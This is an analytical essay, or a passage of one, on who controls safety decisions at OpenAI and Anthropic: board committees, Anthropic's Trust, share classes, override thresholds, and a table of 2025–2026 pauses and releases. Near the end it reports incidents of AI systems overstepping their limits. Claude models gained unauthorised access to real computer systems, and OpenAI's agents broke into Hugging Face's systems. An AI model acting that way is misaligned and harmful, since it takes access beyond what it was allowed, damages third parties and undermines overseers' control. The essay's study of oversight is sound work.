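The committee's chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, and any other safety information they get. These rights would have done little for the directors who learned of ChatGPT from Twitter, because managers had not told the full board about it. The approval right is more useful here, since managers cannot get consent for a release without disclosing it. But they might not ask for consent if they do not see a launch as a safety decision.

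The Foundation's best source of information may be its right to the company's resources. OpenAI Group must give it free access to the research, AI models and employees that it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could presumably use this right to have engineers test an unreleased model and report directly to it. But those engineers would return to jobs under the company's managers, which might make them cautious about what they reported.

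Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the Foundation had no chief executive of its own in September 2026. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the for-profit company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". His testimony suggests that the Foundation had not built its own technical team, but it does not prove that the committee lacks help, because he was answering a question about safety research.

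Christiano's appointment should make the committee better at judging what managers tell it, because he has evaluated frontier models for the US government. He is also unlikely to be complacent. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within three years at 15%, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptable. He added that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify.

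In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. They could give the committee an independent source of information if they report to it directly.

#### Is the Foundation's control "illusory"?

Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. A list of the nonprofit's rights cannot answer that objection, but Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit partly does. He said that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that nobody had resisted. This is evidence of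 some real authority, but it does not show what would happen if managers refused a request.

### A successor, staff support and outside enforcement

The 2023 board lost partly because it had no successor chief executive who would defend its decision. The new agreements do not require the company to have a candidate ready, and the Foundation has no direct right to choose the chief executive. The directors would have to prepare a successor on their own initiative.

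The agreements cannot make employees accept a dismissal either. The restructuring may have given employees more reason to resist one, because those who own shares now hold conventional stock with uncapped gains. But the committee can block a model without dismissing anybody, and employees would have less reason to resist that.

Outside enforcement has improved the most. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice. California's attorney general can take disputes over the memorandum to a San Francisco court, and senior company executives must be available to meet his office every quarter. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. The attorneys general already had authority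 over the nonprofit in 2023, but they now have specific promises to enforce, and the public does not have to rely on shareholders to sue.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware would probably act too late to stop a model release, because no clause requires OpenAI to warn either state before a launch. The notice requirements cover changes to OpenAI's structure and to the authority of its Safety and Security Committee. California's memorandum with OpenAI lets the state hire experts at the OpenAI Foundation's expense, but only to review the structural changes that require 21 days' notice.

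### The planned share listing

OpenAI disclosed on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing but had not decided when to go ahead (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights would survive a listing. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofits, wrote to the US securities regulator to demand full disclosure of the governance risks to investors (CFi.CN, 2026, *OpenAI IPO治理风险巨大 投资者警惕非营利控制*).

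The company needs the Foundation's approval to weaken the Foundation's rights, so a stock market listing would not end them by itself. The greater danger is that the Foundation would agree to give up Class N control if banks or large investors said the shares would sell for much more without it. Nine of the eleven board members who would make that decision also owe duties to the company selling the shares.

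New shares would also dilute the Foundation's stake and make it easier for investors to remove directors. If the stake fell from 26% to 15%, the other shareholders would need about 78% of their own shares to remove a director over the Foundation's opposition, compared with 90% at the time of the restructuring.

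## The powers of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust on paper

Anthropic's Trust elects only part of the company's board, whereas the OpenAI Foundation appoints the whole board of the company it oversees. Since Anthropic's stock market listing, the Trust has shared formal authority with the founders. Anthropic described the new arrangement in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. It filed the prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it before the shares began trading.

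### The design of 2023

In 2023 Anthropic had five directors. Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's lawyers, explained that the Trust would elect one director at first, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising targets. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* said that the trustees would elect a majority of the board within four years and that investors would have a seat of their own.

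The Trust is a purpose trust, which means its trustees serve an aim rather than particular people. They must use their powers so that the company combines the pursuit of profit with its mission. In an ordinary trust, the people it benefits can sue trustees who neglect them. According to Morley and colleagues, the company can enforce Anthropic's Trust, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. They do not list members of the public, so trustees would probably face a challenge sooner for neglecting profit than for neglecting safety.

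The designers also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic wrote that the required majority would grow as the Trust's power grew. Morley and his co-authors called this shareholder power a failsafe against the trustees' actions. Neither account gave the percentages.

The trustees are also entitled to advance notice of some major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which summarises the company's charter as it stood in early October 2026, gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and of most of the company's shares. The trustees cannot veto these actions, but notice gives them time to ask their directors to object, or to replace directors who won't. If "transfer" means handing over the model weights, an ordinary release may not require notice, because customers who use Claude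 over the internet never receive the weights.

By October 2026 the board had seven seats. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Holders of preferred stock, the kind that investors in private companies usually buy, had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust had the right to fill the other four seats but had filled only three, with Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. (loops inferred by elimination that the Trust chose Liddell.) The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The Trust had the right to appoint a majority of the board, but its appointees held only half of the occupied seats.

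### Five classes of shares

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One per share on general matters, including the directors outside the Trust's seats | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
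| F | The co-founders' company, Founder LLC | 50.1% of the total on general matters, including the directors outside the Trust's seats | No |
| T | The Trust | Election and removal of the Class T directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's Class N shares let business partners invest without general voting rights. If a partner sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become Class A shares and the buyer gets the votes. OpenAI's Class N shares have almost the opposite effect, because they let the OpenAI Foundation appoint directors.

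The Class F share's 50.1% of the vote is fixed. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, which relays a CNBC report, explains that the founders' voting power does not depend on their economic stake and that new shares do not dilute it. If Anthropic doubled the number of Class A shares, together they would still carry 49.9%.

The founders first vote among themselves on how to use the share. Each continuing founder has one vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A majority directs the whole 50.1%, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four of the seven founders can therefore decide any ordinary shareholder vote. Dario and Daniela Amodei have two votes, so they need at least two other founders to form a majority.

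A Los Angeles Times columnist wrote in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that public shareholders would have "zero voice" in how the company is run. That is nearly true of votes decided by a simple majority, because the founders can always win them. Public shareholders could still affect the outcome of votes that need a larger majority, which might include a vote to override the Trust.

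The founders also gained influence over the board. Under the prospectus, they can decide the elections for the three seats that are not the Trust's, including the one that investors used to fill. stol.it's *Anthropic plant vor Börsengang Gründerstimmenmehrheit*, a German-language report from before the filing, had said that the founders would not control board elections, but this is true only of the Trust's seats.

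### Does the Trust choose three directors or four?

According to most reports on the prospectus, the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, or four of the seven directors. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* instead reports that the Trust elects three directors and other shareholders elect three. It says the Trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

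The HeadTopics description of the seventh seat is too specific to dismiss, even though HeadTopics compiled the article partly with AI from other outlets' reports and gives the founders 51% of the vote instead of 50.1%. Anthropic wrote on the cover of the prospectus that the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors", who together make up a majority of the authorised board. A majority of seven is at least four, so the seventh director must hold a Class T seat, but "generally" allows for an exception to the Trust's control over that seat. The two accounts are therefore compatible, and the Trust most likely has four seats and can fill three of them without anyone's consent.

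Stock exchange rules help to explain how a founder could have a say over the fourth. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company". Anthropic qualifies because the Trust can elect most of its board. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on the nominating committee. That committee may limit the Trust's power over the board.

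A right of consent is weaker than a right to choose, because the founders could turn down the Trust's candidate but could not install someone the Trust had not nominated. If both sides want the seat filled, they will probably settle on someone neither strongly dislikes. Such a director might be very good at judging safety arguments, but the Trust could not rely on her vote and could not remove her without the committee's consent.

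The founders' hold on the nominating committee may not be permanent, because boards normally choose the members of their own committees. Unless Anthropic's charter or bylaws fix the membership, the Trust's three directors and the seventh director could vote to replace Daniela Amodei on the committee, which might then approve whomever the Trust wanted. The founders would therefore have good reason to look closely at the first person nominated under the new rules.

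### Counting votes on the board

The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. The trustees would have to elect directors willing to do it, or replace directors who were not. Anthropic intends the Trust to have five trustees. If they decide by majority, three trustees and four directors would be enough to remove Dario Amodei. The trustees cannot tell the directors how to vote, because the directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders.

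The table below assumes that the Trust's directors vote together and the three directors elected by other shareholders oppose them. "The fourth director" is the one who may need the committee's consent.

| Seats filled | If the Trust fills all four seats alone | If the committee must accept the fourth director |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | The Trust's directors win 4–3 | 3–3 without the fourth director, who decides |
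| All but the fourth director's | 3–3 | 3–3 |
| All but one of the Trust's other seats | 3–3 | 3–3 if the fourth director votes with the Trust's other two, otherwise 2–4 |

A single vacancy is therefore enough to prevent the Trust's directors from winning a vote on their own, whichever account of the fourth seat is right.

Before the listing, the chief executive had a casting vote to break ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter again just before the listing, so this vote may no longer exist. Its importance depends on whether managers need the board's approval to release a model. If they do and the directors split 3–3, the Trust's directors have stopped the release, unless the chief executive, Amodei, can approve it with a casting vote. If managers may release the model unless the board forbids it, a 3–3 vote to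 forbid it fails with or without a casting vote.

If the Trust controls all four seats, it can end a tie by filling the vacant one. If it needs the committee's consent, the founders might be able to keep the fourth seat vacant. They would have little reason to fill it while Amodei had a casting vote. If he had no casting vote, they would be more willing to compromise, because a deadlocked board could not approve a large contract or appoint a senior officer over the objections of the Trust's directors.

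A vote to dismiss Amodei would be unusual because he would have an obvious conflict of interest and could not use a casting vote. Under Delaware's default rule, a motion needs a majority of the directors present. With one seat vacant, three votes for dismissal would fall short if all six directors attended and Amodei abstained, but would be enough if he stayed away and only five were present.

During OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. His case was strong then, because the Trust was entitled to only one director in five. It is weaker now, because four directors who agreed could lawfully dismiss the chief executive, though the staff might not accept the decision, and the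 Trust can choose at least three of those directors on its own.

### Overruling the Trust

Delaware law makes it difficult for the founders to abolish the Class T share by rewriting the charter, even with 50.1% of the vote. The board has to propose a charter amendment before shareholders can vote on it, and a class of shares normally gets its own vote on an amendment that would weaken its rights. The Trust holds the only Class T share, so it could block such an amendment.

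In the charter in force before the listing, loops found nothing that would let other shareholders override the Trust. One clause allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary common stock, but only with the consent of the Trust and large majorities of several other classes. Any override would therefore have to be in the Trust Agreement, the private document that governs the trustees. A clause there could change who the trustees are or how they must vote, bypassing the Trust's veto without amending the charter.

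Some accounts put the threshold for a shareholder override at 85% of the votes. If such a rule exists, it must come from the Trust Agreement or the charter that took effect at the listing. The figure may instead be the majority that must join the Trust in converting its share, which would make it an extra protection for the Trust rather than a way to override it.

If the rule is an override and the founders' Class F votes count towards it, the founders have 50.1% of the vote and need 85%. The other 34.9 percentage points would have to come from Class A, which has 49.9%, so the founders would need about 70% of the Class A vote.

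The founders also own Class A shares, which makes their task somewhat easier. Dario Amodei owns about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Financial Express reported that the amended prospectus lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, including some options and other rights to shares. If each of the seven founders owns about 2%, together they own roughly 14%.

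| Assumption | Founders start with | What they need from other shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| They own no Class A shares | 50.1 points | 34.9 of 49.9 points (70%) |
| They own 14% of all shares, and every share is Class A | 57.1 points | 27.9 of 42.9 points (65%) |
| They own 14% of all shares, and a quarter of all shares are Class N | 59.4 points | 25.6 of 40.6 points (63%) |

The last row assumes, only for illustration, that a quarter of the shares are Class N. Those shares carry no general votes, so the founders' Class A shares make up a larger part of the vote.

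Turnout could matter as much as shareholders' opinions of the Trust. If the rule requires 85% of all existing votes, rather than 85% of votes cast, not voting has the same effect as siding with the Trust. In the first row of the table, if a fifth of Class A votes went unused, the founders would need about 87% of the remaining Class A votes. Many small investors never vote, so such a rule would protect the Trust quite well even if few shareholders cared about it.

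If the Class F share does not count, shareholders would need 85% of the Class A vote for an override. The founders would then hold 14% of that vote and would need a few more votes from other shareholders to block an override. If a quarter of all shares were Class N, the founders would hold nearly 19% and could block one by themselves.

Under either version, outside investors could not realistically end the Trust against the founders' wishes. If the Class F share counts, investors cannot reach 85% without the founders, because Class A carries only 49.9%. Fried and Reiter praised an arrangement in which investors could remove a mission's guardians, but here investors would need the founders' support.

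### The employees' vote

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. An 85% rule would explain this only if employees owned about two-thirds of the Class A shares not held by the founders. A separate vote of the Class E shares would explain it much better. In September, stol.it reported that Anthropic planned an employee class with the deciding vote on certain questions, and the prospectus does restrict Class E to limited matters.

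Mowshowitz is therefore probably describing a second way to overrule the Trust, one that needs no outside investors. It would be easier than the first, because the founders would have to persuade people they work with every day rather than the managers of hundreds of investment funds. If the rules instead require both the employees' consent and an 85% vote, the Trust is a good deal safer than Mowshowitz suggests.

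Requiring the employees' consent gives the Trust more protection than letting the founders act alone. Some of the staff joined Anthropic because of its safety mission, and they can judge a dispute over a model better than most shareholders can. If the company has 5,000 employees with one vote each, 2,500 can block an override that needs a simple majority, and 1,667 can block one that needs two-thirds. Whether a determined minority of researchers could protect the Trust therefore depends on the threshold.

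But employees depend on the founders in ways that outside shareholders do not. Managers hire and fire the employees who vote, and if a company doubles its staff in a year, newcomers will hold half the votes. Employees may also worry about their careers if managers can find out how they voted. Class E shares carry no economic rights, but many employees will also own ordinary shares and would lose money if a cautious board delayed a profitable model.

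OpenAI's staff had no comparable shareholder vote in 2023 and had to threaten to leave. Anthropic's employees could help the founders defeat the Trust without resigning, or side with the Trust and deny the founders the votes they needed. Employees who sided with the Trust still could not use that vote to force a release or a delay, because the founders' 50.1% would decide ordinary shareholder matters.

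The founders may not need to hold the vote, because trustees who expect to lose may avoid a confrontation, just as the managers in Aghion and Tirole's theory avoid proposing plans that a board will refuse. The founders would also have reasons to hesitate. Abolishing an independent safety body for objecting to a model would look terrible, and a failed attempt would show the trustees that the staff supported them.

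### When founders leave

The founders' special vote lasts only while at least three of the seven keep a minimum number of shares, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO*, which relays a report by The Information. Four founders can control the Class F share while all seven remain, but two could control it if only three remained.

The rules for founders who leave could matter in a dispute. Only a "continuing" founder votes inside Founder LLC, but the reported condition for keeping the Class F share concerns share ownership, not employment. If "continuing" means still working at the company, the board could remove a founder's vote by dismissing them. That would not bring the Class F share much closer to its end, and the remaining founders would still direct the full 50.1%.

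Once most founders have left and the Class F share is gone, Class A shareholders will elect the three directors who don't hold the Trust's seats. The Standard reported that the board will also divide into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms. In an ordinary company, staggered terms slow a hostile buyer, who has to win two annual elections to gain a majority. At Anthropic, such a buyer could win at most three seats while the Trust kept the other four.

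Staggered terms could also limit the Trust's power to remove its own directors. By default, Delaware law lets shareholders remove directors with staggered terms only for cause, such as serious misconduct. A disagreement about whether to release a model would not qualify. The Trust could remove its directors without cause only if the charter overrode this default or if the Class T directors did not have staggered terms.

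The Trust would be stronger once enough founders had left Anthropic. No single group would control the other three seats, and an override that depended on the founders' support might become impossible, since an 85% vote would require agreement among a very large number of unconnected shareholders. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company at that point, but this goes a little too far, because trustees elect directors and directors mostly oversee managers.

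The Trust will therefore be weakest while the founders are still at Anthropic, which could be many years. If the most dangerous decisions about AI are made in that period, the Trust may gain more power too late to affect them.

Anthropic has also planned for the end of the Class T share, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to the prospectus. If someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the share, the directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose. Those rules would be a weak substitute because they leave directors wide discretion and few people can enforce them.

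### Is the Trust powerless on paper?

In designing the Trust, Morley and colleagues wanted some directors to be chosen by people with no financial interest in the company. They did not make the Trust as powerful as possible, because they also wanted to assure investors that reckless or incompetent trustees could not ruin their investment. The shareholder override provided this assurance. The company could hardly have raised the vast amounts of capital it needs without offering investors some protection.

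AI Lab Watch, a blog that examines AI companies' safety practices, replied in 2024 that the Trust might be powerless. It objected mainly to the secrecy around the override. Without knowing the threshold, outsiders could not tell whether a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, held enough shares to remove the trustees. The trustees might obey such investors even if the power were never used. The blog allowed that someone else might need to step in if the Trust went wrong, and it did not argue that the Trust should be as strong as possible.

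About two weeks later, AI Lab Watch obtained the charter from the State of Delaware and found the voting thresholds for changing the provisions about the Trust. It wrote in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that it was slightly reassured to find nothing worse, but that all its concerns remained in some form.

The new share classes partly reduce the concern that Amazon and Google, which both invested heavily in Anthropic, could vote to end the Trust. Strategic partners now mainly hold Class N shares, which have no general votes. If Amazon and Google are among those holders, they could not vote to end the Trust under any rule that counts only ordinary votes. They may still have influence that does not come from their shares.

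The more serious doubts now concern the founders, who run Anthropic from day to day because they hold its senior jobs. Mowshowitz expects them to keep running it indefinitely through the Class F share, but that share mainly protects them from other shareholders. Only the board can remove them from those jobs, so the fourth Class T seat is very important. Without that director's vote, the Trust's directors cannot dismiss anyone unless a director from the other side votes with them or stays away.

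There is a case for trusting the founders with this much power. According to The Straits Times, the prospectus calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and they have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity. The pledge reduces their personal interest in profit but does not remove it. Anthropic reached a market value of $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, according to Times Leader's *Anthropic’s IPO launch filled with contradictions*. At that price, a 2% stake is worth $35 billion, and a founder who gave away 80% of it would keep $7 billion. The founders also want to succeed in what they have spent years building, and they could sincerely believe that a risky release was safe. An independent body is most useful against that kind of error, but if the founders can overrule it, they may do so when they feel most certain.

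Another doubt is whether the Trust has enough expertise in AI safety. Mowshowitz describes it as a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and the board's makeup partly supports his view. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan, who runs a drug company, and Liddell, who worked in government. Narasimhan brings useful experience from an industry that has long tested dangerous products, but neither man is an AI researcher. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they may be unlikely to discover the best decision themselves. They would then have to rely on managers unless they could commission tests from people who understood the models.

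Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told reporters that the Trust can hold Anthropic accountable on safety only up to a point. He thinks public benefit status would help most if someone offered to buy the company. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, he gave the example of Twitter, whose directors felt obliged to accept Elon Musk's very high offer even if they doubted that he should control the service. A public benefit corporation could consider more than the price. Anthropic's board would also have to approve a merger before shareholders voted on it, so the Trust's directors could refuse a bad one if the fourth director voted with them.

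Anthropic's directors have more freedom than OpenAI's in decisions about safety, because they must balance the mission against other interests, while OpenAI's may consider only the mission. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* reports that Anthropic warned investors in its filing that the board might not resolve such conflicts in their favour. But the law also allows the board to favour investors, so the Trust has to choose directors who will give safety enough weight.

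*Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026) is an interview with the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita about the prospectus. He and Frazier used his research into unequal voting rights to consider what would make a commitment to safety last when it is in "stark tension" with profit. By that standard, Anthropic is well protected against outside investors who would prefer faster releases. It is less well protected against its founders and employees, who can probably overrule the Trust. Many of them own shares that would be worth less if a release were delayed. Their knowledge of the models might make them more cautious than other shareholders, but the rules do not require them to be.

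Two private documents, the Trust Agreement and a separate Voting Agreement, could settle much of this. Anthropic had published neither when loops wrote on 7 October 2026, though loops thought the listing might lead to their publication. The Trust Agreement should show who can overrule the trustees, with what majority, and whether the Class F votes count. It may also restrict whom the trustees can choose as their successors.

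The Voting Agreement has attracted less attention but could be just as important. The charter implied that the Trust was a party to it, and loops thought it might bind the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. A promise to elect a particular person, or to consult the founders first, would limit the Trust's choice even for the three seats it appears to fill freely.

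## Who decided to release, restrict or pause models in 2025 and 2026

When an AI developer writes "we paused training", it may mean that a security team stopped some jobs, that the chief executive gave an order, or that a board committee withheld its consent. The table lists the main decisions about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2025 and 2026, and what is known about the role of the board, its safety committee or the Trust in each. "Not established" means it is not known whether any of them took part.

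| Date | Decision | Who made or announced it | Known part of the board, committee or Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI adds safeguards as its models approach its High threshold for biology | OpenAI | Not established |
| By January 2026 | Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings join Anthropic's board | The Trust | The Trust appointed both |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Anthropic | The earlier policy called for board approval after consulting the Trust |
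| Early 2026 | Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | Anthropic | Not established |
| Spring 2026 | Anthropic limits the release of Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Trustees reportedly encouraged it |
| By May 2026 | Two requests to delay OpenAI models | Safety and Security Committee | The committee made both requests, according to its chair |
| Mid-2026 | Temporary ban on selling two Anthropic models to foreigners | US government | The order came from outside the company |
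| Summer 2026 | OpenAI pauses some frontier training for two weeks and larger runs for longer | OpenAI | OpenAI named no board or committee |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI pauses work on Astra that falls short of new security controls | OpenAI | OpenAI named no board or committee |
| 31 August 2026 | Anthropic reports pauses in some testing and training | Anthropic | Not established |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra with limits on its hacking abilities | OpenAI | OpenAI's safety announcement named no board or committee |
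| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training of some of its most capable models | OpenAI | Not established |
| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI confirms that it has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, through its head of safety systems | Not established |

The Trust, its trustees or OpenAI's committee took definite action in three of these thirteen cases. There was no case in which directors publicly overruled managers who wanted to go ahead.

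### What Anthropic's Trust did

The Trust's clearest acts were appointments. In a January statement (Anthropic, 2026), the Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, thanked two departing trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, for work that included appointing Kreps and Hastings. Choosing directors may be the most useful thing trustees can do, if shared aims matter as much as Aghion and Tirole's theory suggests. But appointments work slowly, and during the incidents of summer 2026 the Trust had one director fewer than it could have had, because Kreps's seat was still empty.

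The Trust was also short of trustees. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). If nobody else joined or left, the only trustees between January and July were Shah, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Richard Fontaine. All three were running other organisations for most or all of that time. The change in safety policy, the dispute with the Pentagon and the release of Mythos Preview all happened in those months.

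Trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially about AI's risks and its effects on society. They reportedly encouraged the company to release Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group. If so, managers consulted them early enough for their advice to matter, unlike OpenAI's outside directors before ChatGPT's release in 2022. The episode is weaker evidence of the trustees' power, because managers may have wanted a limited release anyway. It would be much stronger evidence if the trustees had talked managers out of a planned wide release.

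For most of this period, Anthropic's written policy entitled trustees to information about releases but gave them no veto. Under the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether to deploy a model that needed stronger safeguards. They had to share their decision, and the reports behind it, with the board and the Trust before going ahead.

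In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The earlier version required the board to approve any changes after consulting the Trust. If Anthropic followed that rule, its directors approved loosening a limit on the company, and the trustees had a chance to object. The trustees may have accepted the argument that pausing alone would let less careful rivals get ahead, or they may have objected without success.

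The old pledge was useful to directors because it let them ask a fairly simple question, whether the safeguards were adequate. Under the new policy, a director who wants a pause may also have to show that Anthropic is far enough ahead of its competitors to pause. Managers know much more than directors about the company's lead, so the change probably moved some real authority from the board to managers.

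Managers have also turned down business without any known pressure from the Trust. Anthropic refused terms that the Pentagon, a very large customer, wanted. Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief* reported that the standoff over military "red lines" led the Pentagon to blacklist Anthropic's technology, and that the company was challenging this in court. A board would have found it far harder to force such a decision on a reluctant chief executive.

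The US government, which had no seat on Anthropic's board, later imposed an export control order that temporarily stopped the company from selling its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreigners.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and it then planned an independent review with METR. Its post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, reported that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. Six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, which concerned models without adequate safeguards. The August pauses were a response to specific failures, so the two are not quite comparable, but the episode suggests that managers' judgement at the time mattered more than the written commitment.

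When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, Dario Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment to be confident that its systems were safe. He added that it would not give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times. The promise does little to bind his successor, but because it is public, directors can cite it if they ever want to delay a model against Amodei's wishes.

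### A trustee who became an executive

Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined the Trust in January 2026 and left it in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Business Standard reported that he would answer to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. She had publicly welcomed him to the Trust less than seven months earlier.

There is no sign that he did Anthropic any favours as a trustee. In January he was planning to lead a research centre and a scholarship programme at Stanford University from the summer, so he probably did not join the Trust to get a job at the company. He left the Trust when he took the job. Anthropic gained an executive with long experience of government when it badly needed one.

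The greater concern is how his move affects the remaining trustees. The main reason to expect independent judgement from them is that they have no financial stake in Anthropic. But the rule covers only what a trustee owns today, not what Anthropic might pay her next year. If a trustee thinks she has a 10% chance of an executive job worth $20 million, that prospect is worth $2 million to her, and she could lose it by annoying the managers who would hire her. Even if she never consciously thinks about it, she might find their arguments a little more persuasive.

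A waiting period of, say, two years between leaving the Trust and working for Anthropic would reduce this problem. The company would lose some good recruits, and a few candidates might refuse to become trustees. Those drawbacks seem small for a body whose main qualification is that its members have nothing to gain.

How trustees are replaced could also affect their independence. Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". Consultation helps them avoid plainly unsuitable candidates, but it also lets managers argue against anyone who might cause trouble. Over several appointments, this could produce trustees who sincerely agree with management on most things. They would meet every test of financial independence but seldom have a reason to use their powers.

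Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined the Trust in October. AI is not his main field, but he led a large supernova project and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. His years of judging other people's technical claims may strengthen the Trust by helping him see whether its directors are asking managers the right questions.

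### OpenAI's pauses and the two Astra models

In August and September 2026, OpenAI published more detail about its decisions than most companies would, but little about who at the company made them. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, then an unreleased model. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls.

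In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had also committed to safeguards while developing any Critical model, whether or not it planned to release the model. Managers could therefore have ordered the pause without consulting any director. The safety committee could have met by telephone that night, but it would have had little time to study the evidence.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) says the company then began a separate pause, stopping some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. OpenAI held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted one on 28 August after new safety and security requirements were in place.

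Restarting probably deserves more of a board's attention than pausing. After a serious incident, managers have strong reasons of their own to stop. A few weeks later, people are less alarmed, expensive equipment may be idle, and the same managers must judge whether their repairs are good enough. If the committee's approval right covers training, the committee could require its consent before anyone restarts a paused run. OpenAI has not said whether the committee had any part in the restart of 28 August.

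OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which it would use to judge later models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company's new monitoring added roughly 20% to its computing costs. Managers' acceptance of such a large increase is good evidence that they took the incident seriously. But a committee that approves releases one at a time has limited power if managers can rewrite the standard each release must meet, so it would also need a say over the framework.

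#### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get it first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and developers would get it in the following days. Only a small group of trusted testers would be able to use its strongest hacking abilities.

凤凰网's Chinese-language report *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026) said the Safety and Security Committee had the final say over new models, including Astra. That fits the approval right in the 2025 agreements. If that right works as written, the committee consented to the release of Astra, the first model OpenAI had classed as Critical. But no committee vote or order on Astra is publicly known, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day of the release, mentioned neither the board nor the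 committee.

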